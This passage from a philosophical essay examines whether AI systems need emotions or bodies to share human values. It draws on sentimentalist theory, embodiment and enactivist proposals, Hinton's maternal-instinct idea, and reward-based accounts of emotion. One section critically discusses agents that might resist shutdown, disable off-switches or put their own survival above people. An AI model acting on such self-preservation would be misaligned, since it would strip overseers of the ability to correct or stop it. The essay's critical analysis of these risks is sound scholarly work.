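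Prinz accepts relativism but argues that moral debate can continue. People can criticise a morality on grounds of consistency, stability or well-being, which he regards as values outside morality. He also compares moral rules to money, which exists independently of any one person's attitude to it. Ramirez, in *Critical review*, finds this relativism well defended. It explains how moralities change, but it doesn't explain what a society that stably and consistently approved of slavery would have got wrong.

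Jones (2006) raises a related objection in *Metaethics and emotions research*. Suppose someone condemns an act and then learns that disgust induced by hypnosis fully explains her verdict. Jones argues that she will withdraw the verdict if she is competent with moral concepts, because genuine moral judgements must respond to reasons. Prinz could reply that hypnotic disgust doesn't come from a lasting sentiment, but this reply doesn't cover a verdict based on lifelong prejudice, which is just as lasting.

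### D'Arms and Jacobson: fitting emotions

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson can say that the prejudiced person is mistaken. On their view, something is shameful if and only if shame at it is fitting. An emotion presents its object as having certain features and is fitting only if the object has them. Fear presents a dog as dangerous, so fear of a harmless dog is unfitting.

A man might be ashamed of his stammer all his life. If Prinz's account of wrongness also applied to shame, the stammer would be shameful for him as long as he was disposed to feel ashamed of it. On D'Arms and Jacobson's account, his shame can be a mistake no matter how long he has felt it or how many people would feel the same. He may know that it is a mistake and still feel it, since judging that something is shameful is different from feeling ashamed of it.

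A fitting emotion isn't always a good one to have. When a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, envy may be fitting, because she has something desirable that you lack. But envying her may be unkind, and it may make you miserable. These are reasons to stop envying her, but they don't show that your envy isn't fitting.

This distinction helps with the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. If "admirable" meant only that there is sufficient reason to admire someone, then a demon who will hurt you unless you admire him for making this very threat would be admirable, because you have an excellent reason to admire him. But he plainly isn't. In Kauppinen's version, a dictator has technology that detects faked emotions, so pretending won't help. The definition counts a reason of the wrong kind. Sentimentalists can't exclude it by counting only reasons that show someone to be admirable, because that would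 define "admirable" in terms of itself.

D'Arms and Jacobson's solution is to count only reasons that bear on whether the emotion is accurate. The threat makes admiring the demon useful, but it doesn't give him the courage or skill that might make admiration accurate. Another solution, which Kauppinen finds plausible, is that the threat is only a reason to want to admire the demon, not a reason to admire him. Hearing that a woman risked her life to rescue a stranger can lead directly to admiring her, but a threat can't, so someone who gave in to it would have to make himself admire the demon by some other means.

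The accuracy solution raises the question of whether the emotion or the value comes first. If admiration is accurate because its object is admirable, then the value seems to exist already and the emotion only detects it. Christine Tappolet accepts this and holds that emotions represent values that don't depend on them. D'Arms and Jacobson instead appeal to human concerns. They think people have a real reason to be disgusted by an object associated with the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele, because human beings care widely and deeply about the histories of the things around them. A creature without that concern could examine the object closely and not find it disgusting.

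Fittingness thus accounts for error better than dispositions do, since a whole society can have unfitting emotions. But it explains less, because D'Arms and Jacobson explain values using another evaluative notion, whereas Prinz reduces them to psychological facts. A sceptic can ask D'Arms and Jacobson what makes a human concern worth having. For alignment, being able to describe errors probably matters more than reducing values to psychology.

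### Rationalist objections

Rationalists doubt that much follows from evidence linking emotion with moral judgement. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, argues that moral judgements could still be beliefs even if nobody ever made one without emotion. Similarly, running always raises the heart rate but doesn't consist in a raised heart rate. This is a good objection to sentimentalist claims about what moral judgements are, but it doesn't affect the claim that moral facts depend on emotions, which many sentimentalists combine with the view that moral judgements are beliefs.

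Joshua May argues that moral judgement depends mainly on reasoning, much of it unconscious. He cites studies in which people's verdicts change with details such as whether a harm was intended. But Hume agreed that much reasoning must often come before the feeling. Someone angry with a neighbour may become less angry on learning that the neighbour had just lost his job, and a sentimentalist will say that the new fact changed the verdict by changing the feeling. The two sides still disagree about whether the facts could settle the verdict without any feeling.

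G. E. Moore's open-question argument challenges views such as Prinz's. If "wrong" meant "what people are disposed to disapprove of", it would make no sense to grant that people are disposed to disapprove of an act and then ask whether it is wrong, just as it makes no sense to grant that an animal is a vixen and then ask whether it is a female fox. But the question about the act does make sense, so the two expressions can't mean the same. The usual reply is that expressions with different meanings can still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. The argument is less of a problem for D'Arms and Jacobson, because asking whether disapproval is fitting is already asking an evaluative question.

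Michael Brady objects to the claim about knowledge by pointing out that emotions need reasons in a way that perceptions don't. You can explain why you think there is a dog outside by saying that you saw it, but being afraid of a bridge is a poor reason to think it dangerous. Defenders reply that a frightened person would cite the rotten planks, and that her fear makes the planks strike her as a reason to turn back. Brady allows that emotions direct attention to the features that matter. This is weaker than saying that emotions perceive values, but it would still make emotions useful to a system trying to find out what someone cares about.

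### Evolved emotions as a guide to value

A more sweeping objection starts from biology. Natural selection favoured emotions such as disgust, parental love and loyalty to the group because they helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. If moral beliefs rest on these emotions, they result from a process that had nothing to do with moral truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were true. Richard Joyce compares them to the belief of someone who thinks Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because he once took a pill that causes people to think so. Napoleon did lose, but once the person learned about the pill, he would no longer be justified in holding the belief on that basis.

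According to David Enoch, the objection assumes that what is adaptive differs greatly from what is good. If it is at least somewhat good for people and their children to survive, then parental love is a roughly accurate guide to what is good, and reasoning can correct its errors. This reply looks circular because it uses one evaluative belief to defend others. But as Katia Vavova notes, the objection also relies on an assumption about what is good, since without one nobody could say that what is good differs from what is adaptive.

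Sharon Street's reply suits sentimentalists better. She answers the objection by denying that there are moral truths independent of what people value, so evolution can't have led people's emotions away from them. On her view, the true evaluative judgements are those that would remain after people had tested all their evaluative judgements against one another. But her view brings back a difficulty that Prinz faces, because it implies that a person whose values were cruel but perfectly consistent would be making no mistake.

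The objection is also hard to limit to emotion. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer have used it only against gut reactions, such as the feeling that one must not push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. They exempt the impartial weighing of costs and benefits. Guy Kahane replies that the aversion to suffering behind such weighing evolved too. Many ordinary preferences, such as the taste for sugar, also evolved, so developers who worry about evolved emotions gain little by relying on choices instead. The objection does show that nobody should trust emotions uncritically. Kauppinen concludes that they need training or regulation, partly because they favour people's own groups.

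### Two people with the same ranking

Suppose two cousins, Ana and Ben, each ask an AI assistant to deal with an invitation to their uncle's birthday. They can stay at home, drop in for an hour or stay for the weekend, and both rank the options in that order. Ana is afraid of her uncle, who drinks and has hit her. Ben has never been afraid of him, but despises him for cheating their grandmother out of her savings.

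The ranking is enough to handle this invitation, which the assistant should politely decline for both Ana and Ben. But it omits what each emotion is about. Ana's fear presents her uncle as dangerous, while Ben's contempt presents him as having behaved disgracefully. This difference matters when circumstances change.

| What happens next | What it means for Ana | What it means for Ben |
|---|---|---|
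| The uncle stops drinking and has been peaceful for years | Her fear may no longer be fitting, and she may want to consider a visit | His contempt is as fitting as before |
| The uncle repays the money and apologises | He is as dangerous as before | His contempt may no longer be fitting |
| The uncle suggests a video call | He can't hit her, so she may agree | He would still have to be friendly to a man he despises |
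| The uncle asks the assistant for their new addresses | Giving him hers could put her in danger | Giving him his might lead to an unwelcome visit |

An assistant with only the ranking would have to treat the cousins alike in all four cases. The request for addresses is the most serious because a mistake there could get Ana hurt.

A defender of utility functions can represent the difference. Let d be 1 if the uncle is dangerous and 0 if he isn't, and let c be 1 if he has cheated their grandmother without making amends and 0 otherwise. If staying at home has a utility of 0 for both cousins, the utility of dropping in might be:

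Ana: U = 1 − 3d

Ben: U = 1 − 3c

At present d and c are both 1, so visiting has a utility of −2 for each cousin, and both stay at home. If the uncle stops being dangerous, the utility rises to 1 for Ana and stays at −2 for Ben. The formulas can therefore represent the cousins' different reasons. However, the assistant can't tell from their present choices which formula belongs to whom. It could find out by watching what they do as circumstances change, but by then it might have given away Ana's address. It would do better to ask her why she doesn't want to go.

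Emotions can also be mistaken, and then the assistant may need to do more than follow the ranking. Suppose the grandmother gave her savings away freely, but Ben believes a false rumour. The assistant should tell him the rumour is false. Defenders of ideal preferences would agree, since Ben might rank the options differently if he were well informed.

Prinz's view and D'Arms and Jacobson's have different implications if Ben despises his uncle for having a foreign accent and would still do so however well informed he was. On a view like Prinz's, the contempt is part of Ben's values unless it clashes with other things he cares about. On D'Arms and Jacobson's view, it is unfitting if an accent doesn't make anyone contemptible. Neither view implies that the assistant must make Ben visit his uncle. But the difference matters if the assistant later helps Ben choose between job applicants and has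 learned to rank people with that accent lower. On a view like Prinz's, it may be representing his values faithfully, whereas on D'Arms and Jacobson's it is spreading his mistake to new cases.

To satisfy sentimentalists, a representation of values would therefore need to record what each emotion is about and which features of its object provoke it. Prinz would also want it to record how lasting the disposition to feel the emotion is, and D'Arms and Jacobson would want it to record whether the object has the features that the emotion presents it as having. The wrong-kind-of-reason problem applies here too. If a chatbot offered users a discount for every answer they rated highly, users would have a reason to give high ratings, but the answers would be no better.

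A sentimentalist can accept an appraisal theory of emotion instead of a bodily one such as Prinz's, so none of this implies that values need a body. It also doesn't imply that whoever learns values must feel them, just as the colour-blind chemist doesn't have to see red. Hume might have disagreed, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him the view that purely rational beings without feelings could not understand the difference between virtue and vice. Laura Callahan similarly argues that a person fully understands why a racist practice is wrong only if she is disposed to be angry or sad about it. But this kind of understanding requires more than knowing what people value and why. Ana's assistant can learn from her that her uncle is violent and that she is afraid of him, and that is enough for it to keep her address from him.

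## The view that an AI system must have feelings or a body to share human values

Ana's AI assistant can keep her address from her uncle without caring what happens to her. With different training, it might have given him the address and cared just as little. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think this indifference is the real problem of alignment. In their view, a system will reliably respect human values only if things matter to it roughly as they matter to people, which requires a body, feelings or both.

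### Shared bodies and shared moral foundations

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, responds to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand. Cruz grants that this is logically possible but thinks it is very unlikely in practice, because the thesis rests on the idea that intelligence is a reasoning engine to which a designer can attach any goal.

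Cruz argues that general intelligence depends on a body in an environment. A leech's nervous system, when isolated, fails to produce working swimming movements because some neurons fire too slowly without feedback from the water. Ship's navigators think with instruments and crewmates as well as their brains. From these cases, Cruz infers that a machine able to cope with open-ended situations will also need a body, or at least a virtual world that it perceives as if it had one.

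Cruz believes that human morality grew from three conditions, and that an embodied AI would face them too. Resources are finite, so it would have to take account of others who want the same things. It would achieve more by cooperating than by acting alone. And it would live among tools, writing and customs that it could use only by learning how to behave in a culture. Cruz therefore expects the values of embodied AIs to vary no more than human values do.

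The claim that general intelligence needs a body looks weaker now than it did in 2019, since language models without bodies handle a wide range of open-ended tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind them, said in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that a system could in principle learn how the world works from text alone, although seeing and handling objects would be far more efficient. Cruz could reply that language models aren't intelligent in his sense, because he holds that an intelligence too different from ours wouldn't seem intelligent to us. But that reply would make his conclusion much less reassuring, because a system with alien goals that could outwit people would be dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

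Shared morality doesn't follow from shared conditions either. Cruz's own list of ways two agents might settle a conflict over a resource includes fighting and deception as well as dividing it. All of these take account of the other agent, but they aren't all moral. Scarcity explains why agents need rules, but it doesn't ensure that the rules are fair.

Cruz accepts that people routinely do wrong, and he promises only that AIs will be about as well aligned with people as people are with each other. That is a modest promise, since people with the same kind of body have enslaved and massacred each other. Even so, it may be too optimistic for very capable systems. People often restrain themselves because they need others' cooperation or fear retaliation, and an AI much more powerful than people would have less need for their cooperation and less to fear from them.

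### The enactive argument

Enactivism, a school of cognitive science that traces the mind to the activity by which organisms keep themselves alive, holds that things can matter only to a system that has to keep itself in existence. A living cell is such a system. It makes the membrane and molecules that in turn keep it going, a process enactivists call autopoiesis, or self-production. If the process fails, the cell falls apart, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it. Enactivists call telling such things apart "sense-making". A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees, but if the room freezes, that is bad only for whoever lives there.

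Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this idea to AI. Existing methods, he says, try to specify the right objective, but a system can meet an objective in a way no human would consider, such as stopping climate change by getting rid of people. He would rather have the system find the same things relevant that people do. His reasoning, slightly condensed, runs as follows:

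1. What has value for a being depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to a being depends on what kind of being it is.
3. Therefore what has value for a being depends on what kind of being it is.
4. Beings of similar kinds share values.
5. Therefore an AI similar in kind to humans would share human values.

In practice this would mean giving an AI a body, placing it in physical and social surroundings, letting it extend its abilities with tools, and making its continued existence depend on its own activity.

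The argument depends mostly on the fourth statement, which doesn't follow from the third. Even if values depend on a being's kind, a small difference in kind could make a large difference in values. "Share" is also ambiguous. Two shipwrecked sailors with one bottle of water may fight over it because they agree about what is valuable. An AI that needed energy and tried to survive, as people do, would share human values in the sailors' sense, but alignment requires it to value people's survival, which similarity alone doesn't ensure.

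Cannon admits that similarity to humans guarantees nothing, and he cites nuclear weapons as proof of the threat that humans pose to themselves. He claims that an AI like us would at least recognise which problem people want solved, even if it chose a different solution. That would be useful, but a system might learn the same thing by other means. He also acknowledges that the more closely an AI resembles a human, the more it might lose the advantages of a tireless machine.

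Enactivists disagree about whether sense-making requires a living body. Cannon relies heavily on a 2009 paper by Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke about how to build enactive AI. According to *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), Froese has since argued that the most advanced language models are a non-biological form of sense-making, with technology supplying a kind of embodiment. If he is right, sense-making is not enough for alignment, because some existing models would already have it.

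*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* comes closer to Cannon's recipe. It describes a simulated agent that has bodily needs and whose requests and refusals help keep it going. So far the evidence comes from one configuration in a single scripted environment, and the agent has no physical body that could wear out.

### Machines with something to lose

Antonio Damasio, a neurologist known for his work on patients whose brain damage blunted their emotions, reaches a similar position from biology. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) criticize researchers for defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Organisms have their own goal of staying alive. They pursue it through homeostasis, which keeps the body's condition within the limits needed for life, and feelings are the mental expression of how well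 that regulation is going. Man and Damasio propose using soft materials to build robots that would regulate themselves in a similar way and might develop an equivalent of feelings.

Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, describes how Damasio's proposal could bear on morality. An AI would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or health and try to keep them in balance. Good actions would steady these variables and bad ones would upset them. Crable imagines a surgery-scheduling program that starts to favour patients with generous insurance over sicker ones. Under the proposal, neglecting the sickest patients would disturb the program's own balance. Damasio has obtained a US patent on the idea, though Crable reports that AI with this kind of vulnerability may be some way off.

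Leonardo Christov-Moore, Damasio and others made empathy central to the proposal in a 2023 article, *Preventing antisocial robots*. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved to feel something similar. Psychopaths may have cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. In *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) claim that "all machines by default are psychopaths". Damasio thinks an AI will be safe only if it treats harm to others as harm to itself.

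The comparison with psychopaths supports this proposal less than it seems to. A human psychopath who cheats people usually wants something from them, such as money, status or excitement. A machine with no needs lacks those motives, although it may acquire others from the tasks people give it. Giving the machine self-concern before anyone knows how to give it empathy would make it more like a psychopath.

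### From self-concern to concern for others

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to show how care could develop from physical embodiment. They start with an agent that is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs or the program that chooses its actions. Some damage is irreversible, and some states, such as death, leave the agent permanently unable to act. To avoid these states for a long time, the agent should keep its options open, which the researchers describe as maximising its "empowerment", roughly how much its actions influence what happens next.

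Other agents can reduce those options by blocking a path or expand them by repairing a broken limb, and agents that cooperate can usually do more than they could separately. A far-sighted agent will therefore often have reason to protect others' ability to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that the boundary between an agent and the world is not fixed, so the agent may come to treat a partner, or anything else it can reliably predict and coordinate with, as part of the self it looks after.

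The part about cooperation is plausible among agents that need each other. But it makes care depend on usefulness, and people are most vulnerable when they are of no use to anyone. A robot in a care home might gain nothing from a resident with advanced dementia. The idea of an expanding self is meant to fill this gap, but a self that grows through reliability and coordination is unlikely to include an unpredictable resident. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), B. Scot Rousse, one of Christov-Moore's co-authors, grounds human values in care but describes caring itself as morally neutral, because drug cartels care about their operations too.

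Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the question directly in a simulation modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat food or pass it to a Partner who has no other supply. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and at every step high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low. Eating keeps the Possessor's energy high, so passing the food always carries a risk. The Possessor learns by trial and error and earns reward for reducing its need.

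Yoshida and Man varied whether the Possessor could see the Partner's energy level and whether the Partner's need counted as part of its own. Where it counted, they defined the Possessor's total need D as

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

An agent's need is about 0.05 when its energy is high and about 3 when it is low. If only the Partner is hungry, the Possessor's total need is about 1.55, and passing the food lowers it to about 0.08.

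| Condition | Possessor sees the Partner's energy | Partner's need counts as its own | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Almost never to share |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Almost never to share |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | To pass food often, needed or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | To pass food mainly when the Partner was low |

The pattern held in two larger environments where agents had to move around. In one, an agent fetched food for a partner too weak to move, which then recovered. Yoshida and Man also tried hiding the Partner's energy level, so that the Possessor had to infer it from an outward "expression". It did this by learning how its own expressions related to its own energy. Pairs survived about 350 steps when the Possessor only recognised the Partner's need, and 2,100 to 2,800 when that need also counted as its own. The method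 assumes that both agents express their states in the same way, but a robot and a human would not.

These results count against the claim that a vulnerable body leads to care. Agents that looked after only their own bodies let their partners starve, even when they could see it happening. The agents shared only after the researchers had written the partner's need into their goal, and a designer could write the same term into the goal of a system with no body. Christov-Moore and colleagues read the experiment more favourably, as evidence that care appears once the self expands to include others, but the self expanded here only because the researchers wrote that expansion into the agents' goal.

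However, the test doesn't refute their argument about mutual dependence. A run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps, so the Partner's collapse stopped the Possessor too. But the Possessor was rewarded for reducing need, not for lasting longer, so a well-fed Possessor lost nothing when the run stopped. Agents that valued their own long-term survival might have learned to share.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation of an agent that sought variety in its future actions and states. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but it gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move about more when its designers had included the pet's states among those it represented. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes a network that classified handwritten digits while the digits raised or lowered its learning rate. It adapted better than ordinary networks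 when the meanings of the labels changed. This supports the idea that vulnerability helps a system adapt, but the experiment included no other agents, so it did not test whether vulnerability leads a system to care about others.

### Needs that conflict with people's

A machine that has to look after itself has interests of its own, which can conflict with ours. Suppose a care robot will be damaged if its battery drops below 20%, and a resident falls when the charge is at 21%. An ordinary robot has reason to save its battery only for the sake of its work, but one built on Man and Damasio's principles would have a reason of its own to go to the charger instead of helping.

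Shutdown is the most serious case. The kind of agent that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe has a basic drive to avoid states that leave it no options, and being switched off for good is such a state. They concede that the agent might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that a powerful system with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares priorities with people. They also expect it to be cautious about anything irreversible. But this caution would protect the agent's own future options, and the best way to protect those might sometimes be to disable the people who could switch it off.

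Proponents can give a better answer using Stuart Russell's argument, which Cannon quotes at length. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is "dead", so even this robot has a reason to disable its off-switch. If nearly every goal gives a robot a reason to preserve itself, adding bodily needs may not make matters much worse.

However, the coffee robot would protect itself only in order to fetch the coffee. Russell proposes making machines uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would let people switch it off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it is doing something wrong. This would not work for a machine whose overriding goal is its own survival, because the person's wish to switch it off would give it no reason to doubt that goal. Designers could rank human safety above the machine's needs, but then the ranking would produce the safe behavior that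 proponents expected the needs to produce.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton also expects capable AI to try to stay alive and gain control, whatever goals people give it. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that keeping such systems submissive won't work, because they will be much smarter than we are. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI instead. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, who can't bear to hear it cry. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had suggested in 2023 that alignment researchers should learn from people who raise children.

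Unlike Damasio, Hinton wants the machine to care about people more than about itself, which deals directly with the conflict over survival. His proposal also doesn't require a body. He thinks a superintelligent AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its maternal instincts, much as most mothers would refuse to switch theirs off because their children would suffer. This is reasonable, but the same reasoning applies to bad goals. A system that cared only about making money would have just as good a reason to preserve that goal, so designers would need to get the instinct right the first time. Hinton expects some failures, and told TMTPost that other AI mothers would be needed to control a rogue one.

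Some critics object to the relationship that Hinton describes. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of his, told Egan that it was the wrong framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax, would prefer that humans and AI collaborate. A mother expects her baby to grow up, but the humans in Hinton's account might stay dependent forever. Rousse, following the writer Brian Christian, warns that an AI caretaker could spoil people until they lost the ability to care about things. Good caregivers avoid this by helping the people they care for become independent, so the objection may be more a reason to improve the model of motherhood than to abandon the idea.

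Others doubt that machines could have a maternal instinct. TechCentral.ie reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a computer could at best simulate caring, and might stop when its incentives changed. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether even humans have a maternal instinct.

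Thagard's point about biology leaves open whether a machine could behave as dependably as a good mother by other means. Human feeling is also not very dependable. People tire of empathising and tend to avoid it with strangers, while *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) found neither tendency in ChatGPT's expressions of empathy. Those expressions are only words, and don't show what the system would do if helping someone required a sacrifice.

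Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, is more sympathetic. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes a post in which he calls Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own proposal to hardwire AI systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. LeCun regards these as the machine equivalent of instincts, but Hinton mainly claimed that submission will fail.

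Hinton doesn't know how to build his proposal, and when asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a small-scale attempt in which a "mother" network teaches a "child" network to care before leaving it on its own. In one simulated world, people ask the child for water, and the child has two steps to bring some. It would earn more by doing its own task instead, and the water may be poisoned.

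The child learns to give each action a care score. Harmless actions score 1, those that leave a request unmet score 0.2, and handing over poisoned water scores 0. If any action scores at least 0.5, the child may not choose one that scores below 0.5. Among the permitted actions, it chooses the one it values most. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Working on its own task does no immediate harm but leaves the child too little time to help safely, so that action scores 0.2 and only replacing the water is allowed.

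In tests in the water world and a second world involving speech, networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, and the care scores persisted through further learning. The veto is important because, if care only multiplied reward, a large enough reward could still outweigh a low care score. For example, a task worth 100 with a score of 0.2 would come to 20, while a glass of water worth 3 with a score of 1 would come to only 3.

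Balogh also proves that if neither a learner's goal nor its inputs depend on what happens to the other person, changing which outcomes count as harmful does not affect what it learns. Care therefore has to come from outside the learner's own goal, which agrees with Yoshida and Man's findings. The child has no body or feelings, and its veto is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a mother's love. Balogh has no general result about whether a child able to remove the veto would keep it, so Hinton's most important prediction remains untested.

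### The moral cost of machines that suffer

If a machine had feelings, people would have to consider its welfare as well as its usefulness. A robot that learns caution through pain may suffer whenever it makes a mistake, and developers might run thousands of copies of it. *Sentience-Based Alignment Strategies*, a forum post about giving AI genuine compassion, reviews these worries. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a 50-year moratorium on artificial sentience, and in one survey 69% of respondents supported a global ban on developing AI that can suffer. Shutting down a machine with feelings would also be harder to justify, since it might end a life that mattered to the machine.

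One compromise is to allow only machines whose experience is neutral or pleasant. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggest that digital minds should spend the overwhelming majority of their time above the point where experience turns bad. But the post points out that people's concern for others often draws on their own capacity to suffer. An AI that had never felt anything unpleasant might not understand why causing pain is wrong, or might have less motive to avoid causing it.

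Proponents could say that their view requires only the function of pain. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe valence as a signal of whether an agent is becoming more or less likely to stay intact, and they suggest using "proxies" for valence and stress to determine when it should change its behaviour. If these proxies involve no experience, they avoid the moral problem of creating an AI that feels pain. But if an agent with unfelt proxies reliably cared for people, it would show that an AI doesn't need feelings to do so.

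## The defence that utility and reward already have room for emotion

Yoshida and Man got a simulated agent to feed its hungry partner by adding one term to the agent's reward function. Defenders of utility and reward can use that result to argue, against the critics, that the mathematics has room for feelings and bodies, since a single term can represent another creature's hunger. Their first claim is that a utility function can give a number to anything a person cares about, including how she feels. Their second is that emotion may be part of how brains learn from reward, in which case reinforcement learning already describes it.

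### A utility function has no fixed content

According to *Current Emotion Research in Economics* (2016), positive and negative feelings were central to utility in classical economics. Neoclassical economists then ignored them, and behavioural economists have more recently brought them back. As late as 1998, Elster wrote in *Emotions and Economic Theory* that economists and psychologists of emotion had worked in near-total isolation from each other. The neoclassical economists kept a theory of consistent choice, and the defence relies on how little that theory assumes.

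Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out formally. In plain words:

1. The person's preferences are complete, so they cover every pair of options.
2. They are transitive, so they never run in a circle.
3. If she ranks B between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
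4. If she likes B at least as much as A, she likes a chance of B at least as much as the same chance of A, provided that the rest of the gamble is the same.

The third condition implies that, however bad an outcome is, she would accept some small enough chance of it in exchange for a gain. Many people deny that they would accept any chance of death for $10, yet the same people would cross a street, at a small risk of being killed, to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

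Choices that meet all four conditions maximise the expected value of some utility function, and none of the conditions is about money, pleasure or self-interest. If a man is deciding between a job abroad and one near his sick mother, the outcomes can include her company, his guilt if he leaves and the damage to his back from lifting her. They can also include how they came about, such as whether he had to lie to her.

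Describing outcomes in this way can also allow choices that look inconsistent to count as consistent. The economist Maurice Allais devised an example in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 | $2,409 |
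| First pair, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second pair, riskier | $0 | $2,500 | $0 | $825 |
| Second pair, less risky | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 | $816 |

Many people take the safe option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, which violates the fourth condition. Within each pair, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one picks, so they shouldn't affect the choice. Without those tickets, the two pairs are identical.

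A common explanation is regret. Someone who draws ticket 1 after turning down a certain $2,400 will feel much worse than someone who would probably have won nothing anyway. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount and finds this regret as bad as losing $1,000. A 1% chance of it lowers the worth of the risky gamble by $10, from $2,409 to $2,399, just below the safe one. In the second pair she has little to regret and still prefers the riskier gamble. Her choices are consistent once the outcomes include regret.

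### Joy and fear as prediction errors

The claim about learning is more ambitious. A learner in reinforcement learning keeps an estimate, V(s), of the future reward it can expect from its present situation s. After each step it compares this estimate with what has happened:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is a prediction error called the temporal-difference error. It is positive if things turned out better than predicted and negative if they turned out worse. The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction of δ.

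Suppose the student with the late assignment is about to open the professor's reply, which is equally likely to grant or refuse an extension. Having the extension is worth 10, not having it is worth 0, and γ is 0.9, so V(s) is 4.5 before the student opens the email. Reading it brings no immediate reward. Good news therefore gives an error of 0 + 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, and bad news gives −4.5.

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that all emotions are manifestations of this error. The names in the table are labels for kinds of error, and he doesn't claim that they cover everything people mean by the words. (His own equation uses the value of an action in a situation instead of the value of the situation, but the idea is the same.)

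| Emotion | What it is in the theory | The student's case |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | A positive error now | Reading that the professor agrees |
| Distress | A negative error now | Reading that the professor refuses |
| Hope | A positive error in an imagined future | Picturing a yes before opening the email |
| Fear | A negative error in an imagined future | Picturing a no before opening the email |
| Disappointment | A negative error that corrects earlier hope | Reading a refusal after counting on a yes |
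| Relief | A positive error that corrects earlier fear | Reading a yes after expecting a refusal |

Joy and distress need nothing beyond the estimates of value. Hope and fear also need a model of the world for imagining what might happen. Broekens gives the example of his six-year-old son, who climbed on rocks without fear because he couldn't imagine falling. Broekens's wife could imagine it, so she was afraid when she later held the boy at the edge of a ravine, although the climbing had been more dangerous.

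The theory identifies emotion with the prediction error rather than the reward, because feelings depend on what a person is used to. Someone who starts with nothing and wins half a million ends up with the same amount as someone who starts with a million and loses half, but the first is delighted and the second distraught. The theory also explains why pleasures fade. Suppose a man gives his partner flowers every Friday, and her smile is worth 8 to him. He expects nothing at first and corrects his expectation by half the error each time, so his first three errors are 8, 4 and 2. By the fourth Friday he expects 7, and if she doesn't smile, the error is −7.

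Some evidence supports the theory. Brain areas that researchers have long associated with emotion also seem to take part in learning from reward. In computer simulations, Broekens and his colleagues had an agent plan a walk along a slippery cliff, and they measured its "fear" as the negative errors it anticipated. Fear rose when the cliff was closer and when the agent imagined more possible futures, and fell when the agent assumed more control over its steps. This matches what psychologists have found in people, but only in general pattern. Broekens leaves it to future work to reproduce the intensities of emotion that people report in experiments, and psychologists have since run experiments that measure emotion and reward separately.

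If he is right, a defender can argue that alignment researchers lose nothing by leaving emotion out. A system could calculate a person's joy and fear from what she found rewarding and what she expected, just as one can calculate a car's speed from its position at every moment. Broekens is more cautious. He insists that emotion and reward are different, and that both are grounded in a body's needs. In his view, machines that learn from reward only simulate emotion and do not have it.

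### A body in the reward function

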